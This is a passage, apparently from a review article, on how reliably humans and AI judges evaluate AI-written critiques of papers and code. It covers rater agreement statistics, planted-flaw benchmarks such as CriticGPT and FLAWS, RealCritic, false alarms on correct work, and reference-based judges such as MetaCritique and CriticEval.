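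The comparison between reviewers is more trustworthy than any single percentage in the table. In a statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the ratings, differences between papers account for about a quarter of the variation in correctness. Since most papers had one rater, that quarter includes differences in how strict the raters were. A strict rater lowers the figures for every reviewer of a paper, human or AI, so strictness largely cancels out when reviewers are compared, but it still affects the 86.2%.

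Experts did not seem to reject AI claims merely for being unusual. Among AI claims that matched no human reviewer's criticism, 81.8% were correct, compared with 84.4% of the other AI claims, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why experts rejected AI claims

Of the raters' optional comments, 260 described a specific weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what a field considers normal practice. Another 46 comments objected to demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 pointed out that a model had called something missing when the paper contained it. These three kinds make up just over half of the 260 comments, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect claims to them.

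The earlier complaint about the CERN paper belongs to the first kind. The physicists described their signal with a combination of standard curves and took most of the curves' parameters from simulations. GPT-5.2 quoted this passage and objected that the paper did not list the parameter values or supply the statistical model in machine-readable form. Everything in the objection is accurate, and the expert disputed only the expectation that the physicists would publish such details.

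The right label for such a claim isn't obvious. The guidelines suggest "correct", because the information is absent, and then "not significant". Yet Kim and colleagues list ignorance of field norms among the main sources of incorrect claims, so some raters presumably marked claims like this one as incorrect. Two experts could therefore agree about the complaint and still label it differently.

The claim about air quality in China is easier to classify because the manuscript contains an equation for the correction that Claude Opus 4.5 called missing. Raters who disagreed about this claim could settle the matter by checking the equation, whereas nothing in the particle physics paper would settle the other dispute. As evidence for its claim, the model had quoted a single sentence from elsewhere in the manuscript. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the limited amount of text that a model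 can process at once. An agent reads the manuscript, supplementary files and code in turn, and when the material grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary that may omit the relevant passage.

The question's wording adds to the disagreement. Raters could choose "Correct" only if every aspect of the main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to choose "Not Correct" if they had "any slight doubt". "Not Correct" therefore covers claims that are false, partly false or badly expressed, as well as claims the rater is unsure about.

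One AI-written criticism was that a program for simulating molecules solves its central equation without any safeguard against nearly identical training examples, so the simulation "can fail unpredictably". A rater could confirm from the code that the safeguard is absent and still doubt that failures would be common or hard to foresee. Under the guidelines, that doubt is enough for a rating of "Not Correct", but a less literal rater would accept the claim. Some of the 42 AI-written claims that split the raters were probably like this one, with both raters agreeing on the facts. The 13.8% of GPT-5.2's claims that experts did not accept therefore probably overstates how many were false.

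### Splitting an argument into premises

Criticisms that are partly right can be judged part by part. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does this with human-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its data contain 657 points from these reviews: 143 questions, 92 assertions without reasons and 422 arguments with reasons. Fifteen graduate students in AI labelled 573 of the points, covering 40 papers, and three students labelled the other 84 in a pilot study.

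Ryu and colleagues call a criticism "misinformed" if it is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. Raters used a five-point scale, on which scores of 1 and 2 counted as misinformed. They rated 15.2% of the human reviewers' criticisms and 26.4% of their questions as misinformed.

For each argument, a language model wrote out the conclusion and the premises, including any the reviewer had left unstated. A logic program checked whether the premises implied the conclusion, and the model tried again if they did not. The students then scored each of the 1,748 premises, about four per argument. An argument counted as misinformed if at least one of its premises was misinformed.

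For example, one reviewer called the title and abstract of a paper on automatic prompting misleading, partly because the method merely reuses the phrase "let's do this step by step" with different examples. Whether the title is misleading is debatable, but raters can look up the premise about the phrase, and all three gave it the full score of 5. By comparison, a reviewer's bare remark that another paper's findings were "somewhat trivial" received scores of 3, 4 and 4.

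Three students rated each point independently. If their scores differed by two steps or more, they rechecked the point without seeing one another's scores and corrected only clear mistakes. Krippendorff's alpha after this recheck ranged from 0.25 to 0.66 across the five groups of three in the main study, with a median of 0.49. The recheck probably raised alpha, since a student who learns that a score is disputed may suspect it is wrong.

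The evidence that splitting arguments into premises raises agreement comes from comparing AI models' scores with the students' final labels. When the models scored whole arguments, weighted kappa was 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.18 for GPT-5. When they scored the premises and combined the results, it rose to 0.40 and 0.35, respectively. Two other models improved by less. These comparisons do not show whether two people would also agree more. That is plausible, because the three students in a preliminary exercise had disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false statements, each giving more weight to different parts.

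Splitting an argument into premises also has a drawback, because disagreements accumulate. If two raters agreed on 95% of premises and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every premise in only 81% of four-premise arguments (0.95 to the fourth power). Splitting cannot remove these disagreements, but it lets researchers see which premises the raters disagree about, which a single score for the argument does not.

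### Human verdicts as a baseline

Agreement on claims looks rather different when compared with agreement on whole papers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the committees reached opposite decisions on about 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

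These figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. If both committees accepted the same share of papers, that share was about 26% in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Two committees accepting independently at those rates would have disagreed on 39% and 35% of papers, so kappa was about one third in both years (for 2014, 1 − 0.26/0.39, where 0.26 is the observed disagreement). Kappa was somewhat higher for the scientists who judged AI-written claims and lower for those who judged human-written claims, although the comparison is loose because prevalence differed.

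Two committees can reach opposite decisions on a paper even if all their criticisms are correct, because they may notice different faults or weigh them differently. Kim and colleagues estimate that 88% of pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper concern different parts of it. A developer who checks an AI critic only against human verdicts is therefore using a standard that people meet about as often as the NeurIPS committees agreed with each other.

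### What raises agreement

Raters agree more on questions they can answer from the document. Before their main study, Ryu and colleagues asked three students to judge reviews of ten papers and explain what made a criticism poor. When a student's reason was that the paper already answered the reviewer's question, or that the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, at least one of the other two usually agreed. When the reason was that a criticism was minor, unclear or beyond the paper's scope, usually neither of the others agreed. They therefore based their definition of "misinformed" on the first two reasons. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues also agreed more often on whether a criticism was correct than on how important it was, though part of that gap arises because they rated importance on three levels and correctness on two.

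*CLAIMCHECK* (2025) found that raters agreed much more on what kind of objection a reviewer had raised than on whether it was valid. Five AI researchers, who also wrote the paper, labelled weaknesses listed in five reviews. They agreed well on whether a weakness concerned the novelty of the work (alpha 0.78), and moderately on whether it concerned related work (0.52) or insufficient evidence (0.45). When they rated how far they agreed with the weakness itself, alpha was only 0.18. Five reviews are a very small sample, but because the raters had designed the task, unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the low figure.

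Even a factual question can be interpreted in more than one way. One ICLR reviewer asked whether the paper on a method called ReAct could add "self-consistency", a technique that samples several lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer. Two students gave the question a 2, meaning that the paper more or less answers it, and the third gave it a 5. The paper uses self-consistency alongside ReAct, as a separate procedure, but does not apply it to ReAct's own reasoning. Both readings of the question are defensible, so greater care would not have brought the three scores together without a rule about how close an answer has to be.

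Raters also seem to agree more when they are experts in the exact topic. Ryu and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to two students whose research was relatively far from the papers they rated. These students scored 3.1 and 3.5 out of 5 for relevance, against an average of 4.1, and their groups had the lowest alphas of the five, 0.25 and 0.36. The group whose research best matched its papers had the highest, 0.66. There was no such pattern for general research experience, since the group with the fewest publications reached 0.58 and the group with the most reached 0.49. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five groups and each rated different papers. The study by Kim and colleagues can't be used to test this, because all of its raters worked in a field close to the paper's.

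It is less clear that experts agree more when they judge single claims than when they judge a whole critique. For *TADDLE* (2026), a tool that detects poor AI-written reviews, two annotators gave 90 reviews an overall score from 1 to 5. Their scores were within one point on 96.7% of the reviews, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.73. When the scores were reduced to low and high quality, the annotators agreed on 84.4%, with a kappa of 0.64. That is slightly less raw agreement than the scientists reached on AI-written claims, but a higher kappa.

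The difference in kappa comes mostly from prevalence. Calculations from the published figures show that the less common quality label made up about 31% of the annotators' ratings, while "incorrect" made up 13.5% of the scientists' ratings of AI claims. The main advantage of single claims may therefore be practical. Two people who disagree about a claim know what to look up, but two people who give a review a 3 and a 4 may be reacting to different parts of it.

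The labels were even more skewed in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where three domain experts checked whether annotations from an AI pipeline were correct, a task similar to judging critiques. Overall they agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. One pair judged 542 items and agreed on 92.1% of them, with a kappa of −0.014. If the only choices were "correct" and "incorrect", these figures imply that the pair never rejected the same item and that on 43 items one expert rejected the annotation while the other accepted it.

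### Errors that both raters share

Two raters can agree because they have both missed the same thing. A case in the study by Kim and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. GPT-5.2 opened the source code of a paper on neural networks for quantum physics and found that the main text and the published algorithm described the central formula differently. The expert was impressed and said they did not regularly read the code because it would take too long. Kim and colleagues consider the criticism sound. But if the model had misread the code, two raters who do not regularly read code might well both have accepted the claim. The median paper in the study came with 18 code files, and raters spent about seven minutes on each claim.

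Shared background can have the same effect. Two scientists from outside particle physics would probably both have accepted the complaint about the CERN paper, and their agreement would have looked as good as that of two particle physicists who both dismissed it. Experts within a field can also be wrong. If the field is too relaxed about documenting its analyses, two of its members may both reject a criticism they ought to take seriously.

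The raters also knew which reviews came from a model, because they had to compare the AI reviews with the human ones on the rating sheet. If most scientists are more suspicious of AI claims, or more easily persuaded by claims with quotations, their ratings will shift in the same direction, which may increase agreement. This could be one reason the scientists agreed more often on which AI claims were incorrect than on which human claims were, though the clearer layout of the AI claims could explain it equally well.

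Checking disagreements more carefully does not catch mistakes that all the judges share. The three students who worked with Ryu and colleagues rechecked only the points on which their scores differed, so they would have missed any mistake that all three had made.

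## Tests against a known flaw or a known answer

Researchers can expose mistakes that raters share by planting an error in a piece of work, or choosing a task with a definite answer, and checking critiques against the known error or answer. A rater then only has to decide whether a critique names that fault, which is a much narrower question than whether the critique is right.

### Planted flaws in summaries

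In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that labellers listed about 50% more faults in summaries when they could see critiques by a fine-tuned language model. To check that the labellers were not just accepting invalid critiques, the researchers asked some of them to write misleading summaries. Each summary was supposed to contain a severe flaw that takes readers a long time to notice, such as the omission of an important detail. The writer also wrote a critique pointing out the flaw. Other labellers then looked for faults in the summary, with or without the model's critiques, and the writer checked whether they had found the planted one.

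Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the 18-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. The critiques probably helped, but the experiment was too small to show precisely how much.

The researchers also judged 71% of the critiques that labellers wrote with the model's help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so the help does not seem to have made labellers much more gullible. But assisted labellers wrote more critiques, including more invalid ones. The average number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which, combined with the percentages, implies that the average number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A grader who took off a mark for each fault listed would therefore have taken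 off more marks wrongly.

The validity figures are less certain than the result for planted flaws. A writer knew exactly what the planted flaw was, but had to judge every other critique as an ordinary rater would, and could be wrong.

Saunders and colleagues also report that labellers agreed on about 75% of comparisons when ranking critiques by helpfulness. That is about 0.5 after correction for chance, or moderate agreement (see the section on agreement statistics). Labellers agreed just as often when comparing the summaries themselves. If critiques were much easier to judge than the work, as the researchers had assumed, we would expect more agreement on critiques. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, though, because two critiques can be hard to rank even when both are obviously valid.

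### Bugs inserted into code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used planted errors to both train and test CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT answers that consisted mostly of Python code, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

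The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by AI and one made from the contractor's own explanation. Each question used a scale from 1 to 7. For whether the critique pointed out the inserted bug, 1 meant "definitely missed", 4 meant "I'm unsure" and 7 meant "definitely included". The contractor also rated whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three. The overall ratings were the training data for CriticGPT's reward model.

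McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had already noticed. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons.

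### Agreement with and without a known bug

Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or left out a severe problem. People from the same pool answered all of these questions about the same critiques, so this is good evidence that the narrower question about the known bug is easier to answer consistently.

The evidence on overall preference is harder to interpret. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary answer with a low rating. They agreed considerably more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it. It is unclear how much the description helped, because inserted bugs also tend to be more severe. If one critique catches a serious bug and the other misses it, raters may find the choice easy even without a description.

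The treatment of ties may also affect how often raters agree. McAleese and colleagues broke ties at random, so a rater who gave two critiques the same score had a 50% chance of agreeing with the other rater. A known bug that separates good critiques from bad ones probably leads to fewer ties, which would raise agreement even if the raters' other choices were no more consistent.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, in tests that used GPT-4 instead of human raters. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this produced a worse reward model. The experiment did not isolate agreement from other differences, so it is not direct evidence that low agreement harms training. Many unaltered answers contain no severe fault, so a critic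 has less to learn from them. The data set probably shrank as well, since the published token totals and average lengths imply about 5,700 questions with unaltered answers and 7,300 with altered ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the altered code and hide the bug descriptions from half of the raters.

Some ratings were biased even when the bug was known. Contractors typically gave the critique made from their own explanation a higher score than an independent rater did. For the evaluations, the researchers made sure nobody rated their own critique.

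### Bugs caught against false claims

Because longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control the balance. It makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, generates several versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats the process to add further comments. From the 28 critiques this produces, it selects the one with the highest value of

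reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. At any given rate of false claims, CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors without AI help.

The researchers do not know which balance is best for training. Finding out would require collecting separate human ratings with each type of critic, training a model on each set, and comparing the results, which they considered too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data. This could fail, they note, if for example a critic introduces a new, consistent bias into the ratings.

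Two further experiments tested whether critiques improve human judgement, with opposite results. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

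The difference between 24% and 6% combines two effects, since CriticGPT was used to select the answers for review and its critiques also showed the reviewer what to look for. These answers had no flaw known in advance, so some of the 24% may be cases where a reviewer believed an invented problem and lowered the rating by mistake.

The second experiment had a definite answer. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming contest problem, without running any code. One solution had passed the tests and the other had failed. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the critic. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.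 The result still matters because this experiment measured whether people reached the right verdict, whereas the tests with inserted bugs measured only whether a critique mentioned the bug.

### Critiques scored by the corrected answer

Some tests need no rater. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) have the critic correct the solution it has criticised, and they count the critique as good if the corrected answer is right. One problem is to find how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours if two of them need 48 minutes per lawn and the third needs 24. A solution rounded each person's total down to whole lawns and got 9. The critic identified the rounding as the mistake, added up the unrounded rates and reached the right answer, 10.

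Tang and colleagues wanted an alternative to grading a critic by its verdict alone. They had graduate students examine critiques of solutions to mathematics problems, written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had poor analysis. The share of right verdicts with poor analysis is slightly above the 20 to 30% that Wang and colleagues estimated for choices between two answers.

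The benchmark contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science problems from eight existing data sets, and about half are correct. The critic checks each solution step by step until it finds an error, then keeps the steps before the error and rewrites the rest. If it considers the solution correct, it repeats the answer. A critic that approves everything therefore scores about 50%. A critic that reports an error in a correct solution may replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the test penalises false claims of error as well as missed errors.

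The weakness of the method is that a model that is good at math can correct a solution without a good critique. In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the correction in one response, so it can misdiagnose the error and still get the right answer by solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues also had each model solve the problems directly, so their published results can be used to check for this. The table gives averages over the eight data sets for the six models, all of which date from 2024.

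| Model | Solving the problem directly | Critiquing and correcting another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solution they were given and solving the problem themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4o scored 84.6% by critiquing and correcting solutions and 94.9% by solving the problems directly, so the 84.6% is not evidence that its critiques were good. Tang and colleagues instead compare the 84.6% with a 50% baseline, count it as a gain of 34.6 points, and conclude that models are good at finding errors in basic mathematics.

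A stricter standard is that the score should beat both trivial strategies, approving everything and solving from scratch. OpenAI's o1-mini met this standard on five of the eight data sets, while the other five models met it in only 5 of 40 combinations of model and data set, and never by as much as four points. The advantage of o1-mini is uncertain, however, because some of its scores for solving from scratch are suspiciously low. It solved 68.1% of the ARC science questions, on which every other model scored at least 86%, though it was the best of the six on the hardest mathematics problems. Trouble with the required answer format could explain the low scores. If so, solving from scratch is a weaker comparison for o1-mini than for the other models.

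Tang and colleagues anticipated that models might solve the problem instead of criticising the solution. They manually reviewed a sample of 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format. But a critique can follow the format without contributing to the correction. A better test would compare a second model's corrections with and without the critique, or replace the critique with a wrong one and see whether the corrections get worse.

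Some true criticisms also earn no credit because the solution's answer is already right. For the correct half of the benchmark, Tang and colleagues deliberately chose solutions by weaker models, which often reach the right answer through vague or mistaken steps. A critic gains nothing by pointing out such a step. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem in a set of artificial tasks where a program could check the critique's claim itself. In one task, the answer was the sum of two six-digit numbers, and the critique had to name a wrong digit and supply the right one. Few real critiques are simple enough for a program to check this way.

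### Errors planted in research papers

Tests of AI reviewers also use planted errors, which language models now often insert. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with 623 papers accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, introduced an error that undermined it. After filtering, the benchmark had 713 altered papers, 448 with errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with errors inserted by GPT-5. Some of the original papers appear in both groups.

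Each tested model received the altered paper as a PDF and returned up to ten passages that might contain an error, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. Its first passage contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, and at least one of its passages did in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with the error in at least one of its passages in 19.8% of papers.

These scores are low partly because the errors were selected to be hard to find. A fresh copy of GPT-5 rejected as too easy about four fifths of the errors that GPT-5 had written. Another copy then searched for the rest, and Xi and colleagues removed those it found, just over half. Only 5% of the errors GPT-5 had written remained after the whole process. The 39.1% is therefore the success rate on unusually difficult errors, and GPT-5 would probably find a much larger share in an unfiltered set.

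Xi and colleagues had annotators check a sample of the planted errors. The annotators judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be real scientific errors; the rest mostly restated an assumption or limitation of the original paper. For 57 valid errors, two annotators also judged whether each of the five models had found the error. They agreed on 253 of the 285 cases (88.8%), with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

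The scientists who judged AI-written claims for Kim and colleagues agreed almost as often, but their kappa was only 0.47, mostly because their labels were more skewed. The less common label made up 28% of the annotators' judgements and about half that share of the scientists'. The annotators' 88.8% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.52 if their labels had been as skewed as the scientists'. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but knowing the flaw clearly does not remove disagreement. These annotators sometimes disagreed even though they only had to decide whether a passage contained an error they had already read about.

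For the full benchmark, Xi and colleagues replaced the annotators with a program that compares the wording of passages and a model that judges whether they match. This automatic scoring gave the same result as the annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators had agreed with each other. It may do worse on the 32 disputed cases, which the comparison left out. It also gives a tested model credit for finding the right passage even if the model's objection to that passage is wrong, so FLAWS measures only whether models can locate errors.

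Newer tests report higher scores, but the choice of model makes a large difference. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 357 errors inserted into 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same prompt, the models' detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points. Both tests used different errors and papers from FLAWS, so the results are hard to compare, and the gap between 39.1% on FLAWS and 71% in Litvak's test does not show that models improved by that much in a year.

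Litvak also found that the systems often missed different errors, and together they found 93 of the 100. Combining reviewers therefore raises recall, but it also combines their false claims, which Litvak did not measure. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because the remaining text can be entirely correct.

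### Errors that differ from natural ones

A critic that finds planted errors may still miss the errors that people and models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added the search procedure, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones relative to ChatGPT, because it had learned not to report many kinds of error that contractors seldom inserted. Testing it on more inserted bugs of the same kinds would not have revealed this.

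Planted errors can make a critic look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for hardware designs written as code, found that artificial bugs hid the reviewers' tendency to miss some bugs. It recommends that such benchmarks use real defects where possible. FLAWS may instead make critics look worse than they are, because its filters removed the easy mistakes that real papers also contain. A score on planted errors is therefore more useful for comparing critics than for predicting how many faults they will find in ordinary work.

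Real defects have a disadvantage too, because a test can include only those that somebody has noticed. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were easier for people to find than the inserted ones, as expected, since a contractor had already caught them. Neither set represents the natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones where a critic would be most useful.

### Claims outside the reference

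A test with a known flaw shows only whether a critique found that flaw. In FLAWS, GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper. If each success took a single passage, about 95% of the passages it returned did not contain the planted error. Some of these may point to real faults in the original paper and others may be false alarms, but the score does not distinguish between them or penalize GPT-5 for listing nine doubtful passages alongside one good one.

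Other tests count every unmatched claim as false. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 150 planted errors, five in each document, and counts any other finding as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies a fault already in the document. This can reverse the ranking of two critics. Suppose one critic makes eight claims about such a document, of which four match planted errors, three identify other real faults and one is false. Its measured precision is 50%, though 88% of its claims are correct. A second critic makes five claims, of which three match planted errors and two are false. It scores 60%, so it appears more precise than the first.

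The better a critic is at finding real faults that nobody planted, the more this rule understates its precision. A limit on the number of claims can also distort recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes that two of the reviewers it tested return only the five to ten comments they consider most important. If a paper has serious faults of its own, such a reviewer may sensibly report those and leave out a planted error.

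Sometimes the reference answer is open to dispute. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in scientific code and data, warns about cases where the written description does not determine the correct value. Suppose a paper never states which cut-off it used to exclude outliers, and the benchmark treats every cut-off but one as an error. A critic that accepts another reasonable cut-off then loses marks because of a choice the benchmark's designers made.

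### False alarms on sound work

Researchers can measure false claims directly by giving critics work that has no known fault. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on clean copies of the papers as well as on the altered ones. The clean copies may still contain errors that nobody planted, so a person has to check whether a complaint about them is false. Code is easier to check because a program that passes thorough tests should have no serious bug, so a reviewer that rejects it is probably wrong.

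By this measure, AI reviewers of code are often too critical. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their specifications. The models rejected many correct programs when given a simple prompt, and far more when given more elaborate ones. When one model also had to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs on two of the three benchmarks, but it rejected correct ones more often. It would have scored perfectly on those two benchmarks if they had contained only faulty programs.

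The hardware reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* had the same bias. They rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict was the most effective remedy here. Explanations therefore don't always make reviewers harsher, and the order in which a model gives its reasons and its verdict may matter. The paper also advises users to treat the explanations as claims to check, especially those from reviewers that reject often.

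Even these labels depend on the quality of the tests. In *RTLReviewBench*, a design counts as correct if it passes an existing set of simulations, which may not cover every input. A reviewer that reports a real bug in an untested case would be marked wrong, and only a closer look at the design would show that it was right. Unaudited simulations also made the reviewers appear to have a blind spot that did not exist.

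## AI models as judges of critiques

Checking critiques takes experts a long time. In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent 469 hours checking reviews of 82 papers. The researchers then built a benchmark from 78 of those papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on it, which produced about 3,900 claims in total. Checking these claims at the scientists' pace would have taken more than 450 hours, and every new model's claims would need checking too, so the benchmark uses an AI judge.

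An AI judge's verdict on a critique is itself a criticism and can be wrong, so it needs checking too. If another model checks it, that model's verdicts also need checking. This regress does little harm if each level is easier to judge than the one below, and Saunders and colleagues assumed that critiques are easier to judge than the work they criticise. Otherwise, people have to check a sample by hand at some level.

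There is some evidence that judging critiques is no easier than judging answers. In *CRITICEVAL*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score both answers and critiques of answers, and compared each set of scores with people's using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the items identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The models averaged 0.36 on answers and 0.23 on critiques. The strongest model, GPT-4-turbo, reached 0.64 on answers and 0.63 on critiques, although it had a good reference critique to help it score the critiques. The comparison between the two tasks is loose, because a correlation also depends on how much the items differ in quality.

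### MetaCritique: one statement at a time

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tried to make an AI judge's verdicts easier to check by breaking them into small steps. In the main version of their method, MetaCritique, GPT-4 performs every step. It first answers the question and writes its own critique of the answer under review. Then it splits both its own critique and the one it is judging into statements that each convey a single piece of information. To measure precision, it decides whether each statement in the judged critique is true, using its own answer as a guide. To measure recall, it decides whether the judged critique contains or implies each statement in its own critique. It writes out its reasoning before every verdict so that a person can check the reasoning for mistakes.

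One of their examples is a fill-in question. Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick, because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the model has to choose which. It chose Kevin, which is wrong. The critique under judgement began by calling the answer correct and then asked for a clearer justification. MetaCritique split it into seven statements and accepted five. It also found that the critique covered two of the five statements in GPT-4's own critique. Precision is therefore 5/7 and recall 2/5, which gives an F1 of 20/39, or 0.51. (Sun and colleagues print 10/39, but that does not follow from their formula.)

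A critique that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one thus gets 71% precision. The method weights every statement equally, so the most important error lowers the score no more than any other. One of the five accepted statements is advice to explain more concisely and clearly, which isn't really true or false.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 300 critiques of 100 flawed answers. Two postgraduate students labelled each statement, and a third resolved their disagreements. GPT-4's judgments of whether statements were true matched these labels for 89.1% of statements in human-written critiques and 88.0% in model-written ones. Another student labelled a random sample and matched the same labels for 90% and 86% of statements, respectively.

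This score looks human-level, but GPT-4 probably gained only a few points of it by reading the critiques, because most of the statements were true to begin with. GPT-4 judged about 83% of the statements in an average human-written critique to be true, and a judge that always answered "true" would have scored roughly that.

MetaCritique's F1 scores for whole model-written critiques had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with scores based on the students' labels, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4's simple ratings from 1 to 7. However, the scores based on the students' labels used the same formula, statements and GPT-4 references as MetaCritique's scores. A plain rating could reflect people's opinion of a critique very well and still correlate poorly with those scores.

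Another experiment avoids this circularity. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once with each of two critiques, and people compared the revisions. The critique with the higher MetaCritique score tended to produce the revision people preferred, so the scores do partly reflect how useful a critique is.

GPT-4's references may also have favoured critics that resemble GPT-4. In a ranking by MetaCritique, human-written critiques had the highest precision, 83%, but scored lower on F1 than Auto-J, a small open model (64% against 71%). Auto-J was trained on critiques written by GPT-4, so it may have raised the points that GPT-4 would raise. The human critiques were also much shorter, averaging 3.3 statements against 8.1 for the model-written ones in the main test, and a short critique covers less of any reference. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributes. Sun and colleagues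 consider recall unsuitable for creative work, where good critiques may have little in common.

### CriticEval: a reference that people have corrected

Lan and colleagues also used reference critiques, but had human annotators review and revise them. GPT-4-turbo first drafted a critique of each answer, with access to the correct solution for mathematics and code. The AI judge receives the revised reference and the new critique, explains its assessment, and scores the new critique from 1 to 10, with the reference set at 8.

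To find out how much the reference helps, the researchers had three experts score critiques written by four models. They then asked AI judges to score the same critiques with and without the reference. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the judges' scores and the experts' scores.

| Judge | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 0.22 | 0.39 |
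| Claude-instant-1 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Human judges averaged 0.79, so the reference closed about 60% of the gap between them and GPT-4-turbo. It barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use a reference. All four models are now old, and newer judges may need a reference less.

The judges also did better on mathematics and code, where the average correlation between the models' scores and the experts' was 0.23. On translation, summaries, general chat, question answering and harmlessness, it was only 0.03. These averages include many weak models, but the pattern fits the evidence from human raters, who also agree more when a claim has a definite answer.

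A reference critique fits only the answer it was written for. That suits a fixed benchmark, where one human-written reference can be used to judge many critics' reviews of the same answer. It is of little use in training, where a model keeps writing new answers and each would need its own reference. MetaCritique avoids the human work by having GPT-4 write the reference, but then the judge and the reference have the same blind spots. Developers can also train a model specifically to check critiques, as Shao and colleagues did in their work on mathematical proofs, which the section on training discusses further.

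A Spearman correlation, like the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, is not affected by a constant gap between two sets of scores, so a high value does not mean a judge's scores are safe to use with a fixed cut-off.

### Three newer judges and the experts

Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same task as the scientists. Each model worked as an agent with much the same access to the paper and the web as the AI reviewers. The model labelled every claim in all the reviews of a paper for correctness, importance and evidence. The test used the 908 claims that two scientists had rated.

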